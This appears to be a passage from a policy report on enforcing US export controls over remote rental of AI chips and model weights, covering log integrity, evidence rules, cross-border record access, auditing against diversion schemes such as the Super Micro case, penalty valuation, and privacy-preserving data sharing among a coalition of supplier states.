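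Write-once storage blocks changes and deletions until a set date. It would stop a worried manager from editing the entry in 2028, although some products let a senior administrator override the lock. Write-once storage doesn't help if the operator never recorded the assignment.

Some chips can prove their identity by signing a message with a secret key built into the chip, a process called attestation. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using attestation to confirm serial numbers, because a sticker is easier to forge than a key. An auditor can estimate the chip's location by timing its replies to a trusted server nearby. With suitable hardware, a server can also sign a statement about the software it started with, which lets the auditor check that it is running the agreed logging program.

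Attestation could show that the 253 chips were genuine and in Malaysia, but not who was using them. If the operator had falsely registered the tenant as a local bank, its system would hash, timestamp and lock the false name as securely as a true one. The operator could also run some of its chips outside the logging system, and the records would then be incomplete even though nobody had altered them.

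Tamper protection still makes lying harder because the operator has to falsify its records early. If it sends hashes of its logs to an auditor every day, it can't invent a customer after a subpoena arrives. It has to record the false name that day and keep it consistent with the invoices, the bank's books and the tenant's emails. At Cadence, employees failed to keep a false name consistent even within one company's files.

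### Getting the entry accepted as evidence

Prosecutors in an American court must show that a log is what they claim it is. Since 2017, the Federal Rules of Evidence have let them do this with a written certificate from a qualified person instead of an engineer's testimony. Rule 902(13) covers records that a computer system produces, if the certificate shows that the system gives accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data, which the certifier normally checks by comparing hashes. The defence can still argue that a log entry is wrong.

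Prosecutors also face the rule against hearsay, which generally excludes statements people made outside court. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a location marker was not hearsay because the Google Earth program, rather than a person, had generated it. The time and number of chips in the allocation log would probably not be hearsay either, for the same reason.

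The tenant's name is harder to admit as evidence, because an employee typed it in. In a case against the operator this hardly matters, since prosecutors can use a company's own statements against it. In a case against the Texan exporter or the tenant, they would probably rely on the exception for business records. It covers records a company makes at the time as a regular practice, unless the defence shows they are untrustworthy. If the operator only copied the name from the customer's application, the court may want evidence that somebody verified it. Good KYC checks can therefore help make the log admissible as well as accurate.

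A report that the operator prepares after receiving a subpoena is not an ordinary business record. If a company analyst calculates the tenant's TPP for that report and concludes that it crossed the threshold, the defendant in a criminal trial normally has the right to question the analyst in court. Prosecutors should therefore obtain the original log and call their own expert to explain it.

BIS can get logs admitted more easily in a civil case before an administrative law judge, where the courtroom rules of evidence don't apply. The judge can consider any relevant material and decide how much weight to give it. An unsigned log with missing days would probably be admissible, but the operator could argue that it proves little.

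### Obtaining records from another country

The Stored Communications Act generally bars American cloud providers that serve the public from giving a customer's records to BIS without the customer's consent or legal process. A subpoena is enough for the customer's name, payment details and connection times, but more detailed records usually require a court order, and the contents of stored files require a warrant. Investigators can first tell the provider to preserve the records it has for 90 days, and can renew the request for another 90. It's worth doing this immediately, because a request can't recover records the provider has already deleted.

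The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a provider under American jurisdiction to hand over data that it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. This would cover data on AWS's servers in Malaysia, but not necessarily data held by a Malaysian company whose only connection with the United States is buying American chips. The Act also lets the United States make agreements with other countries that allow each side's investigators to send orders directly to the other's providers. The first two were with the United Kingdom and Australia.

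In a criminal case against the Malaysian operator, American prosecutors can ask Malaysia for help under a mutual legal assistance treaty in force since 2009. The treaty is of little use for a civil penalty because it covers criminal matters. Countries also often refuse to help when the conduct would be legal under their own laws, which is a serious obstacle if only American law restricts the rental. The process is also slow. A review group appointed by President Obama found in 2013 that foreign requests to the United States took about ten months on average. At that pace, a log kept for 90 days would be deleted long before the request was answered, unless someone had arranged to preserve it.

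The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since August 2026, is faster. A prosecutor in one member state can send an order directly to a provider in another, which normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. In the weights case, a Dutch prosecutor could use such an order to get the German host's download log. An American prosecutor can't issue one and would need Germany's help. The regulation covers data services only if storage is a defining part of them, so a company that rents out only computing power might argue it is exempt.

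China has the most restrictive law on giving data to foreign courts and law enforcement agencies. Its 2021 Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to give them data stored there without official approval, and its personal information law contains a similar ban. An American court can still order a company under its jurisdiction to produce the data, and may penalise it for refusing, but the staff in China would then have to break either Chinese or American law.

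Although the tenant's parent in the Malaysian case is Chinese, the ban matters less because the operator keeps its allocation log in Malaysia. The ban would matter for emails in Hangzhou that show who asked for the extra 253 chips.

A government that controls the supply of chips can avoid some of these obstacles by requiring access to the records before it approves the sale. The operator then has to cooperate if it wants more chips, whether or not an American court could compel it.

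### Who checks the records

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that chip export controls assume someone can verify who uses the chips after a sale, but provide no way to do it. BIS has tried to provide one through its Data Center Validated End User programme, which began in October 2024 and requires data centres to report on themselves. Validated operators can receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The programme excludes data centres in D:5 countries.

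According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers*, an approved data centre must report to BIS twice a year. It must list the chips it has received, with the dates and the people who received them, explain how it is using its computing power, and name its current customers and what each one does with the chips. To be eligible, it must have a plan for logging and monitoring, agree to visits by American officials, and have its own government give assurances to the United States.

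These reports contain much of what BIS needs to enforce the remote access rule, but they can miss customers who leave between reporting dates. Suppose a data centre reports on 30 June and 31 December. A Chinese company that rented 15,000,000 TPP from January to May would no longer be a current customer in June, so the data centre would not have to report it if the duty were read literally. BIS would do better to ask for each customer's largest allocation since the last report. It would also need to compare some reports with the underlying logs.

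BIS can't do much of this checking itself. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* (2026), Aarne and Grunewald note that it has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. They propose requiring importers of certain goods to hire a private auditor accredited by BIS. Accounting firms, inspection companies and new specialists could apply. BIS would approve each auditor's plan and could penalise an auditor that failed to carry it out. BIS could introduce the requirement through individual licences, or exempt exports from licensing if the buyer used an approved auditor.

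Aarne and Grunewald estimate that about 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a randomly chosen chip's diversion within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' price. That is roughly $3,000 per inspection, which seems low for a visit to a foreign data centre, but even at ten times that amount the programme would cost only 0.05% of the chips' price.

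The 95% figure depends on inspectors noticing a diversion when they visit the right site. If the chance of detection is the same each month, reaching 95% in six months requires a monthly chance of about 39%. If a smuggler fools half the inspectors, the monthly chance falls to about 20% and the six-month chance to 73%. The six-month chance would fall further if the same trick worked at every visit to the same site.

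Aarne and Grunewald designed the programme mainly to detect chips that have been removed from the building. Auditing remote access would take longer, because the auditor would have to examine customer files and allocation logs as well as count servers. They think BIS would need three people for two to five months to set up the programme and six to 14 people to run it, but describe these estimates as highly uncertain.

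### What the Super Micro case means for auditors

The Super Micro case shows how far someone may go to deceive an inspector. The defendants are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026), they had a company in Southeast Asia buy about $2.5 billion of servers, many of which then went to China in unmarked boxes.

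According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the manufacturer's compliance staff grew suspicious as the orders increased, so they put shipments on hold and began audits. Prosecutors say that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, worked with the buyer's executives to control the auditors' access, and helped produce false leases to make it appear that the buyer had enough data centre space. For an audit in August 2025, the group allegedly filled the buyer's storage sites with thousands of non-working replica servers.

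The group allegedly reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection in December. Before the officer arrived, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and move them to the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. The footage was valuable evidence because, unlike the leases and stickers, it had not been made to satisfy an inspector.

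AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. The allegations against them remain unproved. Super Micro is not a defendant.

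Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm that the equipment works, examine stickers for tampering, and check the credentials of the people they meet against names submitted in advance. Auditors of cloud records need similar tests, because a provider could fake a log just as smugglers faked servers.

| Alleged deception | Test for servers | Similar test for logs |
|---|---|---|
| Replicas with moved stickers | Switch on a random sample and check the chips' built-in keys | Run a short job on randomly chosen chips and look for it in the log |
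| False leases | Compare the building's power supply with the number of servers | Compare the chips in the log with power readings and invoices |
| Friendly auditor | Let BIS choose the auditor, or draw one at random | The same |
| Controlled access | Choose the rooms and racks during the visit | Choose the dates during the visit and copy the data directly from the system |

Checking the power supply is an especially useful test. At a peak of 8.4 kilowatts each, 3,000 servers with H100 chips need about 25 megawatts before cooling, far more than an ordinary warehouse can supply. A buyer could answer that it was only storing the servers, but it would then have to explain why it left hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of fast-ageing equipment unused.

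How the auditor is chosen may matter most. If the data centre operator picks and pays the auditor, the auditor has a commercial reason not to look too closely. BIS could reduce this conflict by assigning auditors and changing them every few years. It could also test auditors by sending them to a few sites where it already knows of a violation and checking whether they report it.

### Objections about cost, trade secrets and privacy

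Providers leave detailed logs off partly because of the cost, but logging reads of a few important files is cheap. If 5,000 servers each loaded a model's 1,000 files once a day, the 5 million daily log entries would take up about 5 gigabytes, assuming a kilobyte per entry. At Google's 2019 price of $0.50 per gibibyte (slightly more than a gigabyte), recording them would cost about $850 a year. AWS lets customers choose which events to record, so a developer could log every read of its weights without logging everything else.

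Trade secrets are a stronger objection. A rival who saw a list of customers and their chip allocations would know which of them were preparing large training runs. Customers may also worry that the American government will pass the information on or that someone will steal it. Private auditors could help by examining the logs at the data centre and sending BIS only the names of customers over the threshold.

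A provider can also prove that a single entry was in the log without revealing the rest. It hashes the entries, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. It gives that hash to the auditor in advance. To prove later that an entry from 3 June was in a log of a million entries, it needs to show only that entry and about 20 hashes, one for each round of pairing. This structure, called a Merkle tree, protects other customers' secrets. But it can't show that the provider has disclosed every entry about a given customer, so an auditor sometimes still has to see the full log.

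Logs also contain personal data, such as employees' email addresses and the times they worked. European law requires companies to keep such data no longer than necessary, and keeping every employee's logins for five years would be difficult to justify. The remote access rule requires much less data. A provider could keep the allocation entries and the tenant's ownership records for the full five years and delete most individual logins after a few months. Deleting them would remove some evidence about who controlled the account, so the provider might keep the administrators' logins for longer.

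Some customers may object to American oversight however little data BIS collects. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that monitoring built into American chips could lead foreign governments and companies to look for other suppliers, including in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel. This forecast depends on those suppliers having good enough chips. Monitoring that sends data directly to the United States probably carries more of this risk than logs that stay in Malaysia until an auditor asks to see them.

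## Choosing a charge, a penalty or a cut in supply

Once BIS has a reliable log showing that the Malaysian operator gave its tenant another 253 H100s, it has to choose a response. The options range from refusing the operator's next licence application to asking prosecutors to seek a prison sentence. They require very different amounts of proof, and some have little effect outside the United States.

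| Response | What BIS needs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing more chips | Concern about the buyer or its customers | The provider can't expand with American chips |
| Warning letter | Signs that a violation may have occurred | None directly, but the recipient is on notice |
| Entity listing | Specific facts showing a significant risk to US interests | Suppliers need a licence for specified items |
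| Civil penalty | Proof that a violation more likely than not took place | A fine, often with audits and training |
| Denial of export privileges | A proven or admitted violation, or certain convictions | A ban on taking part in exports covered by the EAR |
| Criminal charge | Proof of wilfulness beyond reasonable doubt | Up to 20 years in prison, and fines |

BIS can refuse a licence without showing that the applicant has broken any rule. Kurland (2024), a BIS enforcement official, told the Senate that the agency uses intelligence in deciding licence applications. BIS can therefore deny a provider chips because of information that officials couldn't reveal in court. It can do this most easily in Malaysia and the four other countries where most advanced chips now need a licence. For a data centre in Japan, BIS would probably have to list the operator or notify its suppliers individually.

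The penalty guidelines of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766*, let the agency send a warning letter when a violation "may have occurred" but a fine isn't justified. The letter strengthens a later case because prior notice is an aggravating factor. BIS sent 455 warning letters and completed 53 administrative cases in the 2025 fiscal year.

Most civil cases end in a settlement, so in practice BIS needs enough evidence to persuade the company that it would probably lose. BIS can settle a less serious case without a fine by imposing a suspended denial order, which takes effect only if the company fails to carry out the agreed training or other measures. If a violation is imminent, BIS can issue a temporary denial order for up to 180 days before it has proved its case. Such an order would suit a case in which a customer is about to rent more computing power.

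### Employee, company, provider or hidden customer

If an employee secretly sold the Californian developer's weights, a criminal charge makes the most sense. Few individuals could pay a fine in proportion to the harm, and the secrecy is evidence that the employee knew the sale was wrong. Prosecutors can charge theft instead if they can't prove an export, as they did with Linwei Ding. The developer may deserve no penalty. BIS's guidelines consider whether managers knew or should have known about the conduct.

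For an American company, a civil settlement is usually the better tool because BIS wants the company to keep exporting lawfully. A suspended denial order puts pressure on a company whose business depends on exports. Criminal charges are more appropriate when staff hid the customer, as they did at Cadence.

A fine is harder to collect from a foreign cloud provider with no American assets, but foreign companies that do business with the United States often pay. *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (Edwards, 2026) describes a $1.5 million settlement with Exyte, a German engineering company whose Shanghai subsidiary helped transfer equipment to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. The Malaysian operator may have no American business to protect, but it does need chips. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, being unable to buy 10,000 new ones would cost it up to $175 million a year in revenue. The threat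 of being refused those chips might persuade it to accept audits and close the tenant's account.

A cut in supply also has drawbacks. The operator's local customers would lose capacity too, and the chips already in the building would keep working, so the Chinese tenant could stay. The operator might also buy Chinese chips instead. BIS is considering import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the American export control system for countries that tolerate evasion of the November 2026 rule. Those measures would hurt many companies that had nothing to do with the rental.

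Listing the hidden customer warns every supplier about it but may not end the rental, because renting out computing power is not itself an export. A listed company renting less than 12,000,000 TPP might still be acting legally if it received no controlled software or data. It could also set up another front company. Since June 2024, BIS has tried to obstruct shell companies by putting some addresses on the Entity List without naming a company. Edwards reports that an affiliate of the camera maker Teledyne FLIR allegedly shipped thermal cameras to one of these addresses eight times. But a cloud tenant receives no shipments and can easily give a different address, so BIS will often achieve more by acting against the provider.

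### What a download, a copy or a month's rent is worth

The maximum civil penalty is about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, according to *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026), testimony by BIS's head of enforcement to a House subcommittee. This formula works well for a machine sold with an invoice, but badly when nobody paid for the item or when the price has little to do with the harm.

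BIS's guidelines base the value on invoices, customs declarations and similar documents. If these documents don't establish the value, BIS may use the item's market value, the economic benefit to the violator, or both. For a lease of American items, it generally uses the value of the lease. The table applies these methods to the intangible cases, using assumed prices and the roughly 822 H100s that the Malaysian tenant has after 3 June.

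| What BIS might value | Assumed value | Maximum for one violation |
|---|---|---|
| Design file downloaded free of charge | $0 | $374,000 |
| The same file, at the fee a competitor would pay for it | $5 million | $10 million |
| Copied weights, at what the buyer paid the employee | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Copied weights, at the cost of training the model | $500 million | $1 billion |
| One month's rent for 822 chips | $1.2 million | $2.4 million |
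| One year's rent for 822 chips | $14.4 million | $28.8 million |
| Purchase price of the 822 chips, at $30,000 each | $24.7 million | $49.3 million |

The two figures for the same weights file differ by a factor of 2,500. The cost of training isn't one of the measures in the guidelines. BIS could offer it as evidence of market value, but a defendant would reply that an unpublished model has no market, or that the market price is what the buyer paid. The guidelines apply to settlements, so a judge in a contested case might choose another method.

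In the rental case, the value may depend on whom BIS charges. If it charges the Texan exporter, which sold the chips, the invoice provides a price. If it charges the operator, which changed the chips' use, the lease is the more natural measure. Even then, the parties could dispute whether the violation involved all 822 chips or only the 253 that took the tenant over the threshold. One month's rent for 253 chips is about $364,000, which gives a maximum penalty of $729,000.

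### Whether every session is a violation

The operator's violation is the transfer of chips to a prohibited use, so the number of new allocations is a better guide to the number of violations than the number of logins. The November 2026 rule doesn't treat a login as an export, so it doesn't support counting each session as a violation. If 50 engineers each logged in once a day for 250 working days, that method would count 12,500 violations and give a maximum penalty of about $4.7 billion for a rental worth $14.4 million a year.

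The number of violations affects the maximum penalty most when each violation is worth little, because the fixed amount of $374,000 exceeds twice the transaction's value when the transaction is worth less than about $187,000. If BIS divided the year's rent into 12 monthly violations, the combined maximum would still be $28.8 million. If it divided the year into 365 daily violations worth about $39,000 each, the fixed amount would apply to each one and the combined maximum would rise to $137 million.

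Downloads raise the same problem more directly, because a download can itself be an export. If an engineer in Shenzhen downloaded a chip design as one archive, the maximum penalty would be $374,000. If he downloaded the same design as 400 separate files, it would be about $150 million. BIS's guidelines offer some protection against this, though they leave the agency a good deal of discretion. It generally doesn't charge several violations for a single export, and it considers whether the violations came from the same underlying error.

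According to Wise, the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS impose penalties connected with remote access itself. Congress or BIS would then have to decide whether to count each login, account or contract as one violation when computing power is rented.

### The clear price in the Applied Materials case

None of this was much of a problem in BIS's February 2026 settlement with Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026) describes 56 alleged reexports or attempted reexports of ion implanters to SMIC between November 2020 and July 2022. These machines fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. Applied Materials began building them in the United States and finished them in South Korea. It argued that the work in South Korea made them foreign products, but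 BIS rejected this.

The transactions were worth about $126 million, and the company and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252.5 million, the statutory maximum. Edwards counts 54 reexports worth $118.45 million, apparently leaving out the other two charges. On either count, the goods had commercial prices, and their average value of about $2.25 million made the number of violations unimportant to the maximum. If the company had allowed 56 downloads with no ascertainable value, the maximum would have been about $21 million, or 8% of what it paid.

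Applied Materials also agreed to two internal audits and a three-year suspended denial order. The Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their related investigations without taking action. The case shows that BIS can obtain a very large civil penalty without a conviction, at least when the value of the goods is clear.

### What enforcement can undo

For physical goods, there are sometimes remedies other than a penalty. BIS's enforcement work in the 2025 fiscal year included 705 detentions and 232 seizures. Kurland also lists a power to have unauthorised shipments redelivered. American officers can't simply collect servers from a building in Malaysia, but a seizure by Malaysian authorities would take them away from the customer.

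The operator of a cluster can end a tenant's access in minutes by closing its account, once investigators have made sure that the operator will preserve the records. This stops further computing but doesn't undo work already done. The tenant may already have downloaded the model it trained, which can take only minutes. A temporary order that keeps a rental from growing may therefore achieve more than a large fine three years later.

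No comparable remedy exists for a copied file. A court can order the recipient to delete it, but an inspector who finds no copy on one computer can't rule out a copy elsewhere. A signed statement of deletion proves little, as Google found with Ding. Suppliers can limit the damage beforehand by making software depend on licence keys, as Cadence did, but anyone who has model weights in readable form can use them without a key.

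### How credit for self-disclosure affects logs

A company can roughly halve its penalty by reporting its own violation before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) learns of it. BIS first decides whether the case is "egregious", meaning particularly serious, based mainly on wilfulness, awareness and harm. For a year's rent of $14.4 million, the starting penalty in an ordinary case is at most $7.2 million if the company reported the violation itself and at most $14.4 million if it did not. Both limits double in an egregious case. BIS then adjusts the amount for other factors, such as cooperation.

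Exyte reported its own violations. Its penalty was close to half the $2.85 million value of the items, and Edwards puts the maximum penalty at more than $5 million.

The discount is a weak incentive if BIS is unlikely to discover the violation. Disclosure halves the penalty, so a company that cares only about the expected fine would disclose only if the chance of discovery was above 50%. Past cases suggest that the chance is often lower. Other considerations, including the risk of prosecution, can favour disclosure. SAP reported itself and avoided charges, while Cadence did not report itself and pleaded guilty.

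Good logs help a provider find violations early enough to report them, but they also give BIS better evidence if the provider doesn't report. BIS treats a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor. A provider that keeps no allocation log may never find the violation, and so may never have to decide whether to disclose it.

BIS's guidelines partly correct for this. The agency can respond more strongly to a business arrangement designed to prevent knowledge, and it gives credit for an effective compliance programme and for producing overseas records. But BIS may struggle to prove that a provider turned off its logs to avoid knowledge when the provider can say it was saving money on storage.

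Licence conditions could make the duty clearer. The $1 million Teledyne FLIR settlement in February 2026 included a charge that an affiliate had failed to keep the records its licence required of product demonstrations in China. BIS could similarly require a data centre to record every allocation of computing power above a certain size. A missing log would then be a violation, and BIS wouldn't have to prove who had used the chips. These conditions wouldn't apply to providers that operate without a licence.

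### Larger penalties and limited staff

The Bureau of Industry and Security reports that civil and criminal penalties totaled about $324 million in 2025, compared with $16 million in 2024. Civil penalties rose from $10 million to $108 million, and criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution rose from $6 million to $216 million. Indictments rose much less, from 112 to 162.

The increase is a poor measure of deterrence because one case accounts for most of it. Cadence's $95 million civil penalty made up 88% of the civil total. Without it, the total would have been about $13 million, only slightly more than in 2024. The 2025 total also reflects older conduct, since Cadence's sales to the Chinese military university had ended by 2020. The Applied Materials settlement alone will make the civil total for 2026 more than twice that for 2025, regardless of whether violations rose or fell.

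BIS's enforcement arm had $87 million in the 2025 fiscal year. The administration's 2026 budget proposed raising that by 123%, to about $194 million. Congress provided additional resources, but Peters told the subcommittee in February that they were still "spread thin" and that the volume and complexity of violations outpaced them. BIS has since described a "major ramp-up" in enforcement staff without giving a number. Its officers at embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of its end-use checks in 2025, and a single officer covers Southeast Asia and Australasia. The *Export Controls Enforcement Act* (2025), a House bill from Representative Kamlager-Dove, would increase the number of officers abroad.

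Peters also argues that the penalties are too low, and contrasts them with a maximum of about $1.2 million per violation under the arms export rules. *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (Office of Congressman Keith Self, 2025) describes a bill that would raise the civil maximum to $1.2 million or four times the transaction's value. That would more than triple the maximum for a free download, but $1.2 million could still be trivial compared with the value of a frontier model. The bill also would not settle how to value the weights.

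A higher maximum fine deters a provider only if it expects BIS to find the violation and collect the money. If the Malaysian operator keeps 30% of the $14.4 million annual rent as profit, it earns about $4.3 million a year. A $28.8 million fine would outweigh that profit if the operator were sure to pay it, but the expected fine is less than the profit if the chance of paying is below 15%. Doubling the fine would lower that threshold to 7.5%. BIS could deter the operator just as much by doubling the chance of detection, which would also end more rentals while they were under way.

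Outside observers doubt that BIS can do this abroad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that the conditions on H200 sales to China are hard to audit and enforce after export. BIS faces a similar problem in checking a Malaysian data centre's tenants. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions how BIS will measure the November 2026 rule's success, and whether better enforcement of the existing controls would have done as much as new licence requirements. BIS can't answer either question with penalty totals. It would learn more by auditing a random sample of data centres each year and publishing how many exceeded the threshold without a licence.

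## Whether a coalition of supplier states could rely on cloud records

BIS can refuse the Malaysian operator more chips based on intelligence it shows to nobody else, but a supplier coalition can rarely act that way. Before Japan stops its companies from selling to the operator too, Japanese officials will want to know why, and they may wonder whether an American cloud company would gain from the refusal.

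### What a coalition needs that one state does not

The evidence has to convince governments that distrust each other's companies. CoCom, the group through which Western countries coordinated export controls during the Cold War, ran into this problem. In late 1985 a whistleblower told CoCom that a Japanese company, Toshiba Machine, had sold the Soviet Union machines for milling submarine propellers. The company denied the sale when the Japanese government questioned it, and the government reported that it had found no violation. Japanese police acted only in 1987, after the United States pressed the case with its own evidence.

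A government can be misled by a company's records, and other governments can't tell whether it made a mistake or is deliberately protecting the company. A coalition therefore needs at least one record that neither the accused company nor its government controls, such as the chip manufacturer's sales list or the findings of an auditor from another country.

Members also have to collect evidence in the same way. If Japanese providers report how many chips each customer has at once and German providers report chip-hours, the coalition cannot add the figures together. Uneven collection would also be unfair, because a country with strict reporting would appear to have more violations than one with lax reporting.

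Finally, members must be able to share evidence without revealing the trade secrets in allocation logs, since some governments own or favour cloud companies. For most purposes, members need only an audited finding that a company with a certain parent had more than an agreed amount of computing power on a certain date. The standard of proof can be lower than in a criminal court if the only consequence is a pause in chip deliveries.

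Existing supplier groups don't produce such findings. The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and technology with both civil and military uses, agree on control lists and tell each other about some of the licences they refuse. Each member then enforces the controls under its own law, and none has a right to inspect another. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites Wassenaar alongside the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as precedents for governing computing power, but only the treaties provide for international inspectors.

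### A common record of large rentals

Suppose Malaysia and Thailand join a coalition and, as in the earlier example, one subsidiary of the Hangzhou company rents 750 H100s in Malaysia and another rents 750 in Thailand. To notice that the two tenants have the same parent company, the coalition needs a common way to identify companies.

The obvious candidate for identifying corporate customers in cloud records is the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that financial regulators introduced after the 2008 crisis to track which companies were trading with each other. Its public database also lists many companies' parents. But a company can decline to name its parent on certain grounds, and the database follows accounting rules, so an owner that controls a company through a private loan wouldn't appear. Each provider would therefore have to record the ultimate parent found by its own know-your-customer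 checks and state the evidence it relied on.

Each allocation entry would include identifiers for the customer, its ultimate parent and any reseller, along with the site, chip model, number of chips, and start and end times. All providers should record times in the same time zone. Malaysia is an hour ahead of Thailand, so if providers used local time, a customer that moved from a Malaysian cluster to a Thai one could appear to have had both for an hour.

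The entries should also refer to a register of chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global register as part of a system for stopping dangerous AI training, in which reviewers would check computing logs afterwards. In export enforcement, the register would show how many chips each provider's log should cover.

Providers would report only large rentals. If they reported only customers above the licence threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, neither the Malaysian nor the Thai provider would report the Hangzhou company. A reporting threshold of 3,000,000 TPP, or about 190 H100s, would cover both rentals. A customer would then have to split its rentals among at least five providers to exceed the licence threshold without appearing in any report. Renting 190 chips at $2 per chip per hour costs about $3.3 million a year, so the rule would affect few small businesses.

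Proposals for preventing dangerous training often use much higher thresholds. Al Ramiah and colleagues give the example of a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, which would take about 100,000 H100s. Reports designed only to prevent such training would miss nearly every customer covered by the November 2026 remote access rule.

### How banks share information about customers

Banks have a similar problem with customers who spread suspicious transactions over several accounts. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets American banks and certain other financial institutions share information about customers they suspect of money laundering or financing terrorism. An institution must first register with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and check that the other has registered. It may then ask, for example, where a customer's money went after it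 left an account. Both must keep the information confidential and may use it only for limited purposes, such as reporting suspicious activity or deciding whether to keep an account open. In return, the law protects them from lawsuits for sharing the information.

Section 314(b) doesn't cover cloud providers. If the Malaysian and Thai providers compared customers today, they might breach their contracts, privacy law and perhaps competition law, because a list of a rival's large customers is commercially valuable. Each member of the coalition would probably need a law that let providers exchange this information and limited how it could be used.

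Extending section 314(b) to cloud providers wouldn't be enough to catch the split rental. Sharing is voluntary, so a provider that was helping the customer could opt out. Providers also share information only when they suspect something, and neither has much reason to suspect a customer renting 750 chips, which is below the limit. To catch the split, the coalition would have to automatically compare records between providers for every customer above the reporting threshold.

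A companion provision, section 314(a), lets FinCEN send financial institutions the names of suspects on behalf of investigators. The institutions must search their records and report any matches. Once a coalition had identified the Hangzhou company, it could send the company's identifier to all the providers in the same way.

Singapore offers a closer model for finding front companies. Since April 2024 its central bank has run COSMIC, a platform on which six large banks can share customer information when they see signs of certain crimes, including the misuse of companies and the financing of weapons proliferation. These banks may hold the payment records that would expose a front company renting chips, but a suspected breach of American export rules might not be enough to let them share that information.

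### Matching customers without revealing the rest

Providers can compare their customer lists without showing them to each other, but exchanging hashes of customer identifiers wouldn't be secure enough. The identifiers are public and number only a few million, so a rival could quickly hash them all and see which ones matched.

A technique called private set intersection avoids this. Each provider turns each parent company's identifier into a large number, *h*, and raises it to a power that it keeps secret. It uses a kind of arithmetic in which nobody can practically work backwards from the result. The Malaysian operator uses the power *a* and the Thai provider uses *b*. They exchange the results, and each applies its own power to the numbers it received. The order makes no difference:

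(*h*^*a*)^*b* = (*h*^*b*)^*a*

If each provider has a customer whose parent is the Hangzhou company, the same number appears in both lists. The numbers for their other customers are meaningless to anyone who doesn't know both powers.

The match doesn't show how many chips the company has in total. That total can be calculated if each provider splits its figure into two parts that look random and sends them to separate computers, perhaps one run by Japan and the other by the United Kingdom. In the example below, the computers drop every full 100,000,000 from a sum, much as a clock starts again after 12.

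| | Part sent to Japan | Part sent to the United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian operator (11,870,000 TPP) | 64,200,000 | 47,670,000 |
| Thai provider (11,870,000 TPP) | 23,500,000 | 88,370,000 |
| Sum | 87,700,000 | 36,040,000 |

The two sums add up to 123,740,000, or 23,740,000 after subtracting 100,000,000. This is the company's combined capacity, nearly twice the licence threshold of 12,000,000. Neither computer's data reveals what either provider supplied unless Japan and the United Kingdom pool their parts. But with only two providers, anyone who knew one figure could work out the other by subtracting it from the total. A further calculation can prevent this by revealing only whether the total exceeds the threshold. The providers would have to repeat the process for each day, because the threshold applies to capacity.

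These methods keep entries private but don't check whether they are true. If the Thai provider believes its tenant is an independent Thai company, the identifiers won't match. Providers could also compare directors, payment accounts and administrators' phone numbers, but this would involve more personal data and produce more false alarms. A dishonest provider could submit the names of companies that aren't its customers to find out whether they rent from a rival. To discourage this, the coalition could send matches only to a central office and have auditors confirm that the rentals exist.

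Even a correct match may not reveal a violation. The remote access rule apparently doesn't add up rentals from unrelated providers, so the coalition would have to agree to count the combined total. Until then, a match would only justify a closer look at the customer.

### Auditors, spot checks and disputed findings

The auditors that Aarne and Grunewald propose would need accreditation from BIS, and other governments might not trust them. A coalition could instead keep a joint list of accredited auditors and choose one at random for each inspection, excluding firms from the provider's home country. It could pay the auditors from a common fund so that none depended on the company it was checking.

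Spot checks should start with the chips, because an auditor who samples log entries will never pick a rental that the operator left out. Suppose the operator has 10,000 H100s and has secretly rented out 800 of them, enough to exceed the licence threshold. An auditor who picks 50 chips at random from the manufacturer's sales list has about a 98% chance of including at least one of the 800, since the chance of missing them all is 0.92^50, or about 1.5%. The operator may claim that a secretly rented chip was idle, so the auditor also needs a power reading or other evidence to disprove that.

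Avellar and Grunewald also suggest random return requests, in which the owner must send back a chip at short notice, and rate this method high for effectiveness. It suits a coalition because engineers from several countries can examine the same chip, so nobody has to trust one inspector's account of a visit. But the chip would show only that the operator still had the hardware, not who had been renting it.

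Now suppose an auditor reports that the 800 chips served the Hangzhou company, the operator says they served a local bank, and the Malaysian government supports the operator. The coalition could handle the dispute in the following order:

1. The operator preserves its records and has 30 days to answer the finding.
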